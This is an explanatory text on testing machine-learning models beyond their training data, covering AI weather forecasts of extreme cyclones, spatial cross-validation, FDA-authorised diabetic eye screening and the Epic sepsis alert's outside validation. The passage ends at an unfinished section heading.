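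This check works less well for an overloaded helicopter. The network's last layer clamps the output to the normalised scale, which ends at the maximum take-off weight of 6,000 kilograms. If the crew unknowingly loads the helicopter to 6,300 kilograms, the estimator can report at most 6,000. The validity flag may still be true, because it depends on the inputs, and the speed, altitude and engine power could all be within their limits. A display could mark any estimate at the top of the scale as "6,000 kg or more".

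## AI weather forecasts: testing on events outside the training record

The statistical tests of the helicopter estimator could not show how it would handle a type of take-off that was not in the test set. Weather forecasters have the same problem with the strongest storms, which are rare, and future ones may exceed any on record. To measure how a model handles such storms, researchers have removed all strong storms from a model's training data and then tested its forecasts of them.

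A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. FourCastNet, which dates from 2022, uses 20 variables, such as wind, temperature and pressure, on a global grid with points about 28 kilometres apart. Each step covers six hours:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, M is the neural network, and θ is the set of numbers it learned in training. Each prediction becomes the input for the next step, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Physics-based models instead solve equations for the movement of air and heat, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as long.

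Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model.

### What an average score hides

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, cite an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5 per cent of the points in global climate simulations. If a model's typical error doubled at those points and stayed the same everywhere else, its global error (root mean square) would change by a factor of

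√(0.995 × 1² + 0.005 × 2²) ≈ 1.0075

This is a rise of less than 1 per cent, which a developer could easily overlook.

The ranking of models can also reverse on rare events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared AI models with ECMWF's main physics-based model. They collected about 249,000 cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the record for that place and calendar month. Most AI models had smaller errors over the whole year, but the physics-based model forecast the record-breaking cases better at almost all lead times (the time between a forecast and the moment it describes). The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

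Scoring only events that broke records can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, because its false alarms don't count. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better. They tested only two years, 2018 and 2020, and only models that give a single forecast.

### Removing the strongest storms

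Developers usually test weather models on years kept out of training. The original *FourCastNet* paper (2022) showed that its model could predict the sharp fall in pressure inside Hurricane Michael in 2018, but called for more rigorous studies before such models could be considered mature for hurricane forecasting. Michael was not in the training data, which covered 1979 to 2015, but other storms of similar strength were.

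In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed storms similar to the test cases from the training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but stronger and rarer than anything in the training data. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In the ERA5 weather dataset, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics corresponds roughly to Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. They defined Category 5 as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

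They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the data, with five different random starts for each, and tested the 25 resulting models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023:

| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Strengthened fairly realistically, but somewhat too little |
| A random quarter, none of it with strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
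| All moments with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere, also a quarter | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Moments with a strong cyclone in the Western Pacific | In that ocean, all storms strengthened, though usually less than with the full data |
| Moments with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, all storms strengthened, but less than with the full data |

Removing a quarter of the data at random, as a control, made little difference. This shows that the model failed because it had no strong cyclones to learn from.

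In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. For each version of the training data, Sun and colleagues ran the five models from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts. With the full data, the storm reached Category 5 in almost all the forecasts, about a day late. Without strong cyclones in the data, all 255 forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days, so a forecaster would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane.

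The usual tests would not have exposed the fault, because the models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Those paths depend on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

### What the two results imply for a stated range

For the models trained without strong cyclones, a reasonable range would be "tropical cyclones with a central pressure of at least 988 hPa". The range has to specify tropical cyclones because the training data still included winter storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air rather than from a warm ocean, and training on them didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. A bounding box on pressure alone would therefore have accepted a Category 5 cyclone.

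Even the better-worded limit doesn't cover a cyclone that starts inside the range and strengthens beyond it. If a cyclone's pressure is already below 988 hPa, the forecaster can see that it is outside the range. But a cyclone at 1,000 hPa is inside the range when the forecast begins, and the forecaster needs the model to predict whether it will strengthen. In the experiment, the forecasts stalled near the limit, so neither the input nor the output would have given a clear warning. The developer would have to add that the model's forecasts can't be used to rule out strengthening beyond the limit, and the forecaster would need another source to judge that risk.

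The tests with one ocean removed suggest that a model may be able to forecast a cyclone stronger than any recorded in the Atlantic if its training data include similar ones from the Pacific. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same possibility for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, the AI model GraphCast predicted well. But the transfer between oceans was only partial, as models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones matched the full-data models on three of the 13 storms there. Similar storms elsewhere in the training data are a reason to test a model in a new region, and the developer should report the result separately for that region.

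Sun and colleagues studied one fairly old model and one kind of event. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but this is still a prediction. Heatwaves or floods would need their own experiments.

### Withholding a whole class of cases

Developers in other fields can use the same method:

1. Choose a class of cases that users may meet but the training data may lack, such as the strongest storms or a family of chemicals.
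2. Remove the whole class, including anything that would reveal it indirectly. FourCastNet's training also compares predictions with the weather 6 and 12 hours later, so Sun and colleagues had to remove the two moments before each strong cyclone as well.
3. Train a control model with the same amount of data removed at random.
4. Test both models on the withheld class and on ordinary cases.

The method requires a lot of computing. Training each of the 25 models took about seven days on four graphics processors, so all 25 took about 700 processor-days. Zhang and colleagues' test on record-breaking events needs no retraining, but it only works if such events have happened since the training period.

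The result also comes from a model that nobody will use, because a developer would normally put the strong storms back into the training data before release. It applies to the released model only by analogy. If a model trained on Categories 1 and 2 can't forecast Category 5, a model trained on every recorded storm may fail on one much stronger than any of them.

Giving rare events more weight in training can't correct this, since there are no examples to weight. Sun and colleagues see more promise in generating strong storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data, but researchers don't yet know how to do this without causing unrealistic forecasts.

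### When neighbouring data resemble each other

Withholding whole groups also matters for ordinary cases if the data come in clusters. In cross-validation, developers divide their data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In random cross-validation, they assign cases to parts at random.

Suppose ecologists measure the wood in 100 forest plots, arranged in ten clusters of ten, and use the data to train a model that maps wood across a whole country. When random cross-validation holds out a plot, about eight of its nine neighbours remain in the training data. Those neighbours have similar soil, climate and trees, so the held-out plot is easy to predict. The error may be much larger in most of the country, where there is no plot nearby. Weather data have a similar problem because the atmosphere changes little in six hours, so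 a time held out at random closely resembles the times just before and after it, which the model may have trained on. Testing on separate years avoids this overlap.

Spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas instead of randomly chosen data points. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) collects examples of the difference this makes. For a map of forest biomass in central Africa, the explained variance ranged from 0.53 to 0.14, depending on how the researchers tested the model. For a global map of soil worms, it was 0.46 with random cross-validation and 0.19 with spatial.

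The lower figure isn't always right. If the plots are spread evenly over the country, every place on the map has a plot nearby, so holding out whole regions tests the model on a harder task than it will face. Critics of spatial cross-validation have shown that it can greatly overstate the error in such cases. To make the test match the model's use, Linnenbrink and colleagues propose that developers measure how far each place on the map is from its nearest plot, then divide the data so that the held-out plots are at similar distances from the training plots. In a simulated map of the Amazon, this method gave reliable error estimates for both scattered and clustered plots. When the model had to map a new region, every form of cross-validation underestimated the error.

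### The area of applicability

A map can look equally detailed everywhere, even where the model had no comparable data. The area of applicability is the part of a map where the error measured in cross-validation can be expected to hold. Like the distance measures chemists use, it compares new cases with the training data. The threshold comes from the cross-validation itself:

1. For each held-out plot, calculate how much its predictor values (such as rainfall and satellite readings) differ from those of the training plots.
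2. Use these differences to set a limit.
3. Calculate the same difference for every place on the map, and exclude the places above the limit.

If the held-out plots had differences of up to 0.4, a cold mountain forest with a difference of 0.7 would be outside the tested range. The developer can leave that forest blank on the map so that users don't have to check the range themselves.

A measured error applies only to the area that the test represents. Random cross-validation tests the model on plots very similar to the training data, so the small error it gives applies only to a small area. A developer who quotes that error for the whole map will usually understate the map's error, because spatial cross-validation, which represents a larger area, usually gives a larger error.

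The method can only use the model's predictors. Two forests may have the same climate and satellite readings but contain different amounts of wood because loggers cleared one 40 years ago. If the model has no data on logging, both forests may appear to be inside the area.

### How hurricane forecasters use AI guidance

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. Its forecasters compare them with physics-based models and consensus forecasts, which are averages of several models. Every six hours, they issue an official forecast of each storm's position and maximum wind for up to five days ahead.

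Forecasters also look at ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from one model with small variations. A narrow spread suggests the storm's path is fairly certain, but only if the spread has matched the errors in the past. They check this with the spread/skill ratio, which should be close to 1. If the members typically differ from their average by 60 kilometres and the average is typically wrong by 100, the ratio is 0.6 and the ensemble is overconfident. The average can also hide distinct possibilities. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, Chalumeau and colleagues show ECMWF's physics-based ensemble splitting into several clusters of positions.

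After the season, the NHC compares every forecast with its best estimate of what the storm did. It reports the error and the skill, which is the improvement over a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For a storm's path, the baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and historical averages. Comparing forecasts with this baseline accounts for easy seasons, when even a poor method has small errors. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report that official forecasts in the Atlantic had an average position error of 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) after 12 hours. Their skill was 52 per cent, which implies a baseline error of about 42 nautical miles. After five days, the official error was 162 nautical miles (300 kilometres).

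| 2025 season | Atlantic | Eastern North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Official position errors, compared with the previous five years | Lower at all lead times, by up to 14% | 15–30% lower, with several records |
| Official wind errors, compared with the previous five years | Higher, especially when storms strengthened rapidly | Lower at all lead times |
| Google DeepMind's AI model, compared with official position forecasts | Slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | Better from 48 to 120 hours |

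The NHC dated this report 30 March 2026. On the same timetable, its figures for the 2026 season would appear in spring 2027.

The comparison in the last row is limited because the Atlantic had only 13 storms, and DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first two. The forecasters could also use DeepMind's forecasts, so the errors in the official forecasts don't show how well they would have done without AI.

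A model that forecasts a cyclone's path well may still forecast its winds poorly. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted paths better than its physics-based model but had essentially no skill on wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). One likely reason is that coarse gridded data smooths out a cyclone's strongest winds, so a model trained only on such data predicts winds that are too weak.

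DeepMind's developers corrected this by adding records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data. Alet, Andersson and colleagues report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) that the resulting model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicted wind speed three days ahead 3.75 knots more accurately than a specialised US physics-based model. Its average position error after five days was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Many of the researchers work for Google, but the team also includes Cangialosi and other NHC staff, and Martinez of Colorado State University.

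Alet and colleagues show that a model can forecast extreme storms well when its training data include enough of them, and they say their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extremes. Sun and colleagues asked about storms stronger than any in the training data. Testing a model on later years answers that question only if such a storm occurs in those years.

### When agreement between models is evidence

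As with toxicity predictions, combining several forecasts helps most when the models make different mistakes. If n models each have a typical error σ and their errors have a correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose five models each have a typical east–west error of 100 kilometres. Their average is typically wrong by 45 kilometres if their errors are independent, and by 92 kilometres if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlated forecasts are also closer together, with a typical spread of about 45 kilometres instead of 100, so they look more certain even though their average is less accurate.

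Shared training data can cause such correlations. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to err on the same record-breaking events, and suggested their common training data as a possible reason. The forecasts of Hurricane Lee are stronger evidence, because Sun and colleagues controlled the training data. In all 255 forecasts, the models trained without strong cyclones wrongly predicted a moderate storm.

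A physics-based model is a better check because it calculates the storm's development from equations. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones correlated with those of physics-based models about as much as the physics-based models' errors correlated with each other, and often less. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to a consensus forecast reduced position errors by 28 per cent on average and wind errors by 6 per cent. The combination predicted wind better than the consensus alone up to five days ahead, even at longer lead times where the AI model alone was worse.

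Checking whether a single forecast obeys the laws of physics is less useful here. In a real cyclone, the wind around the centre roughly balances the difference in pressure. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones, so a forecaster could not use the check to tell useful forecasts from misleading ones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that in two newer AI models, stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as closely as in ECMWF's data, but the winds were too weak and the pressures too high, so a forecaster who compared only the two values would have found the storm plausible.

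AI and physics-based models can also share a starting point. WeatherNext Cyclones and ECMWF's physics-based model both begin from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere. If that estimate understates the strength of a young cyclone, the two forecasts may agree and both be too weak. A direct measurement of the storm's pressure or wind could reveal the error.

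## Screening for diabetic eye disease: approved conditions of use and rejected images

Unlike a hurricane forecaster, who can compare an AI forecast with several others, a family doctor who uses software to read a patient's retina usually has no second reading, because nobody at the practice is trained to interpret retinal photographs. The patient's safety then depends on the developer's evidence and on staff using the software only for the patients and conditions that the evidence covers.

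Diabetic retinopathy is damage that high blood sugar causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It causes no symptoms until its later stages and can lead to blindness without treatment. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

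IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets primary care practices screen for diabetic eye disease. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to give a result without a specialist reading the images, the first such authorisation for an AI system in any field of medicine.

A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An image-quality algorithm checks that the photographs show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If they are, separate detectors look for signs of disease such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and another model combines their outputs into a single result. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) lists two possible results: either the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist,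 or it does not and the patient should return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result.

### The pivotal trial

In 2017 Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. The staff who operated IDx's screening system had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

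The researchers needed a reference standard, the diagnosis they would treat as correct. After each screening, a certified photographer took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the screening images, and scanned the retina's thickness. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results. "More than mild" meant level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), in at least one eye.

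For 819 people, the researchers had both an expert grading and a result from the software:

| Measure | Count | Reported figure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the software detected | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the software cleared | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Usable images: share of people with an expert grading who got a result | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

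The first two reported figures come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. The specificity figure also corrects for a change in recruitment during the trial, when the researchers began seeking patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that enough participants would have the disease.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its targets of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. Both estimates were above target, but the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be below 85 per cent. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent.

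The 25 people whom the software missed were all below level 43 on the severity scale, and it detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy. Misses spread at random across severity levels would have been more worrying.

An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory dataset. Experts had graded that dataset from the same photographs the software received, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. In the trial, the experts had wider and better images, and novices took the photographs for the software. Validation under these real conditions revealed a drop in sensitivity of ten percentage points.

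The trial provides little evidence about some groups. Only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, and if the disease was as common among them as among the others, about three of them had it. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, and they argue that the signs of retinopathy look the same in every ethnic group. That is a reason to expect similar accuracy, but about three patients with the disease are too few to confirm it.

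Later versions rely partly on the same evidence. The record of an update the FDA cleared in 2021 refers to the 2018 trial for clinical data and adds a usability study with untrained operators (reproduced in Innolitics, 2021).

### What the label requires staff to check

The permissible operating range closely follows the trial's recruitment rules. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, the developer's label, limits the software to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It also excludes several groups of patients. The software checks the photographs, and the staff have to check almost everything else:

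| Condition | Who checks it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, well-exposed photographs of the right areas | Software | Image-quality algorithm |
| Age 22 or over, with diagnosed diabetes | Staff | Medical record |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy or macular oedema | Staff | Medical record and a question to the patient |
| No laser treatment or injections in the eye, and no retinal surgery | Staff | Medical record and a question to the patient |
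| No vision loss, blurred vision or floaters | Staff | A question to the patient |
| Not pregnant | Staff | A question to the patient |
| No unusual sensitivity to light, from a condition, a recent treatment or a medicine | Staff | Medical record and a question to the patient |
| Photographs from a Topcon NW400 camera | Staff | The camera's model name |
| Photographs filed under the right patient | Staff | Patient's name and file name |

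A receptionist with a checklist could apply most of these limits, though a patient may not remember an eye injection from ten years ago.

If the staff skip a question, the photographs may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a 58-year-old man has noticed floaters for a week, which can be a sign of bleeding or a detached retina, but the staff don't ask about them. His photographs are sharp and show no retinopathy in the area they cover, so they pass the image-quality check and the software advises him to come back in 12 months. Under the label, he should have been sent straight to an eye specialist instead of being screened.

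The range includes the permitted camera because the trial tested the software with it. The FDA allows EyeArt, a competing system, to be used with two Canon cameras as well as the Topcon. A practice that owns one of those Canons can therefore use it with EyeArt but not with LumineticsCore, even though both systems screen for the same disease.

A negative result also doesn't mean that the eyes are healthy. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. The software wasn't designed to detect glaucoma, and the label warns users of this. The FDA's *TPLC* database of medical devices lists one adverse-event report for this type of software. The 2025 report involved glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye, but the entry doesn't name the product. One report can't be used to estimate how often such cases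 occur, since a missed disease may be discovered years later or never be connected with the screening.

### What a positive result means

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's decision summary, gives a positive predictive value of 73 per cent, meaning that 173 of 238 positive results were correct. That figure applies to a group in which 24 per cent had the disease, partly because of the targeted recruitment. Of the 500 participants whom the researchers recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19 per cent) had the disease.

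A practice that screens its patients regularly may find less disease. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 per cent have more than mild retinopathy, and every photograph is usable:

- Of the 100 people with the disease, the software detects about 87 and misses 13.
- Of the 900 without it, 9.3 per cent, or about 84, get a false alarm, and 816 are cleared.

The positive predictive value is then

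87.2 / (87.2 + 83.7) ≈ 51%

About half of the 171 people with a positive result don't have the disease. Of the 829 negative results, 98.5 per cent are correct. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always gave a negative result would be right for 90 per cent of these patients.

The doctor should therefore present a positive result as a reason for an examination. *Testing for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a patient leaflet from the developer, Digital Diagnostics, says a positive result means that retinopathy "was detected" and needs immediate care. Elsewhere it mentions that false positives are possible, but it gives no figure. A false alarm does fairly little harm, because the patient should have regular eye examinations anyway, but it matters more where specialists are scarce.

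### A fifth of images rejected in Thailand

When Google Health tried its own AI screening system in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses were already photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to a specialist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports from interviews that results typically took one or two weeks when the pictures looked normal. The AI system could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

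Google had tested the system's accuracy in the laboratory and obtained the European CE mark, which also covered its use in Thailand. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) notes that the rules for such approvals focus mainly on accuracy and don't require evidence that patients do better.

Over eight months, Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system had to upload each image. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened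 only ten people in its first two hours.

Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Most nurses felt they could recognise an abnormal retina but not grade it. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

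The system was useful when it did give a result. Nurses could immediately refer patients who tested positive, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own.

Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient to a specialist. This saved some patients an unnecessary journey, but specialists still had to review the images.

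The American trial suggests that the rejection rate depends heavily on time and equipment. Only 64.7 per cent of participants had four usable photographs at the first attempt. The operator could try three times, then give eye drops to widen the pupils, wait up to 30 minutes and try three more times. Without the drops, 23.6 per cent of those who eventually got a result would not have had one. Even with the approved camera and software, a busy clinic that skipped the drops could easily reject as high a proportion of patients as the Thai clinics did of images.

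### When rejecting an image helps

Rejecting a poor image is a form of abstention, and it prevents some wrong answers. But the patient still needs a diagnosis. Suppose the practice with 1,000 patients gets no result for a fifth of them, and that the disease is equally common among the people with and without a result:

| | No patients rejected | 200 rejected, all see a specialist | 200 rejected, half see a specialist |
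|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 171 | 137 | 137 |
| Referrals | 171 | 337 | 337 |
| People with the disease whom a specialist sees | 87 | 90 | 80 |
| People with the disease whom nobody finds | 13 | 10 | 20 |

The table assumes that everyone with a positive result attends. It also assumes, optimistically, that the software would have been as accurate on the rejected photographs as on the others.

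If all the patients whose images were rejected see the specialist, three fewer people go undiagnosed than if the software had classified those images anyway, but the specialist's workload almost doubles. If only half attend, the practice misses more disease than it would have by using the software's classifications.

For a person with the disease, rejection is better than a result if

r > s × p

where r is the chance that the person sees a specialist after a rejection, s is the software's sensitivity on photographs of that quality, and p is the chance of seeing a specialist after a positive result. Suppose the software detects 60 per cent of the disease in blurred photographs and 80 per cent of people with a positive result attend. Rejection is then better if more than 48 per cent of the rejected patients attend. With a sensitivity of 87 per cent, the figure would be about 70 per cent. A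 developer who wants to set the quality threshold well therefore needs to know how patients in that area behave after a referral, as well as how the software performs on poor images.

Limited capacity makes the problem worse. With only 200 appointments, the specialist could see all 171 people referred in the first column of the table, but not all 337. If the specialist sees patients in random order, about 53 of the 90 people with the disease get an appointment. Seeing those with positive results first raises that number to about 76. Reviewing photographs, as in Thailand, could help further. If the specialist could read 150 of the 200 rejected photographs correctly, then of the people with rejected photographs, only the 15 with visible disease and the 50 whose photographs were unreadable would need to travel.

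The burden may also be greater for some groups than others. In the American trial, 29 per cent of participants whose lenses were cloudy or could not be graded had no analysable result, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Many people with cataracts need a specialist anyway, so sending them to one is reasonable. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference by race, but by their counts 34 of 265 Black participants (13 per cent) lacked an analysable result, compared with 34 of 557 white participants (6 per cent). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. These figures include people whose images the expert centre could not grade, so they don't show how many people of each race had images rejected by the software.

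Under the label, staff must retest or refer every patient without a result. This rule matters because ten of the 33 people whose images the software rejected in the trial had more than mild retinopathy (ten of 38 in the FDA's summary). A practice that recorded a rejection as "nothing found" would have missed all ten. Counting them as misses would lower the software's sensitivity from 87 to 83 per cent.

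### Accuracy in later studies

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a larger study in Thailand, also measured the accuracy of Google's system, using data from 7,651 patients. Its accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7 per cent against a panel of specialists, though high overall accuracy is easy to reach when a disease is uncommon.

The study referred 31.5 per cent of patients to a specialist for disease, poor eyesight or unusable images. Regional specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study could not show how much work the system would save. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a commentary on the study, lists this among the questions that remained open.

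*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) compares the system's results with ophthalmologists' examinations. This version of the software grades retinopathy as absent, mild, moderate or severe. For severe disease, sensitivity was 94.4 per cent and specificity 90.5 per cent when the researchers counted only patients with analysable photographs. Every figure fell when they included patients with no photograph or an unusable one. Developers should report both calculations, because clinics also have to care for patients without usable photographs.

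Severe disease is easier to detect, so the 94.4 per cent is not an improvement on the 87.2 per cent from 2017. The reference standards also differed. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33 to 73 per cent of the disease that experts found in detailed photographs. If an ophthalmologist and the software both miss a small lesion, a comparison between them counts the software's answer as correct.

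*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), a review, cites the developer's report that more than 1,000 clinics use the system. The review also describes an unusual contract under which the developer accepts liability for the software's results. This gives the developer a reason to get the results right, but a clinic still has to compare a sample of results with specialists' findings to learn its own error rate.

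### What the user can check

The most useful explanation staff receive is why an image was rejected. The software indicates whether the problem is the area shown or the image quality, so the operator knows whether to re-aim the camera or correct the focus. The next photograph shows whether the correction worked.

A positive or negative result comes with a recommendation but no reasons. The detectors look for particular kinds of damage, so a developer could in principle mark the suspected bleeding on the photograph. The marks would be of little use to staff who can't read retinal images, but the specialist who sees the patient next could check them. The Thai nurses might also have used them, since they could often recognise an abnormal retina and hoped to learn from the system's results.

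Repeating the test doesn't provide an independent check. In a separate study for the FDA, 24 people each went through the whole procedure ten times, with three operators and two cameras. For 23 of them, every result they received was the same. This consistency is desirable, but a patient whose disease lies outside the photographed area will probably get the same wrong answer again.

The doctor can still compare the result with the patient's history. A patient who has had badly controlled diabetes for 20 years is more likely than average to have retinopathy, so a negative result is less reassuring, and the doctor can refer the patient anyway.

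A specialist will normally discover a false positive at the next examination, but nobody examines the eyes of a patient with a false negative until the next screening. The FDA accepted this risk because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may still find it. The trial supports that reasoning to some extent, as the software detected everyone with more advanced retinopathy. But the reasoning holds only if patients come back, and many don't. The practice can reduce this risk by booking the next screening before a patient with a negative result leaves.

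## A hospital sepsis alert: outside validation and retraining

IDx tested its eye-screening software in clinics before the FDA authorised it, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations. They found that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The developer had reported much better results. The developer and the researchers had defined sepsis differently and disagreed about when it began, though neither had miscalculated.

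Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment improves survival, but the first symptoms are vague. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

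Epic Systems sells the electronic medical records that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score for every patient about every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the record and converts the sum into a score. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert appears, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to order tests or antibiotics. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) that took place in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

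Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means that if you paired a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model would give the one with sepsis the higher score 76 to 83 per cent of the time.

### The outside test in Michigan

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They excluded scores recorded after a clinician had begun treating the patient for sepsis, and counted an alert when a score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

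The published counts are enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent, and its specificity was 83 per cent. It gave alerts for 18 per cent of hospitalisations, and 12 per cent of those alerts were correct, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

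An alert gave doctors fairly little information. Overall, 6.6 per cent of patients developed sepsis, so a doctor could assume that risk before looking at the score. The risk rose to 12.1 per cent with an alert and fell to 5.4 per cent without one.

Many of the correct alerts were also for patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

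### Discrimination, calibration and threshold

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients with the condition above patients without it. The AUROC measures this across all thresholds, so changing a hospital's alert threshold doesn't change the AUROC. The Epic model's AUROC was 0.63, closer to 0.5 (random guessing) than to 1.0 (perfect ranking).

Calibration is how closely the stated risk matches the actual rate of sepsis. Suppose the software had displayed a 30 per cent risk with every alert. Staff would have expected about 2,090 cases among the 6,971 patients with alerts, but there were only 843. The developer could correct this by displaying 12 per cent instead. Patients would keep the same ranking, so the correction would not help the model find more sepsis. Singh's team found both poor discrimination and poor calibration.

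Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but it also moves some of the 843 detected patients into the table's "no alert" column. Lowering it does the opposite. The best setting depends on who responds, since a dedicated team can investigate more false alerts than a nurse who is caring for six patients.

### Why the developer's figure was higher

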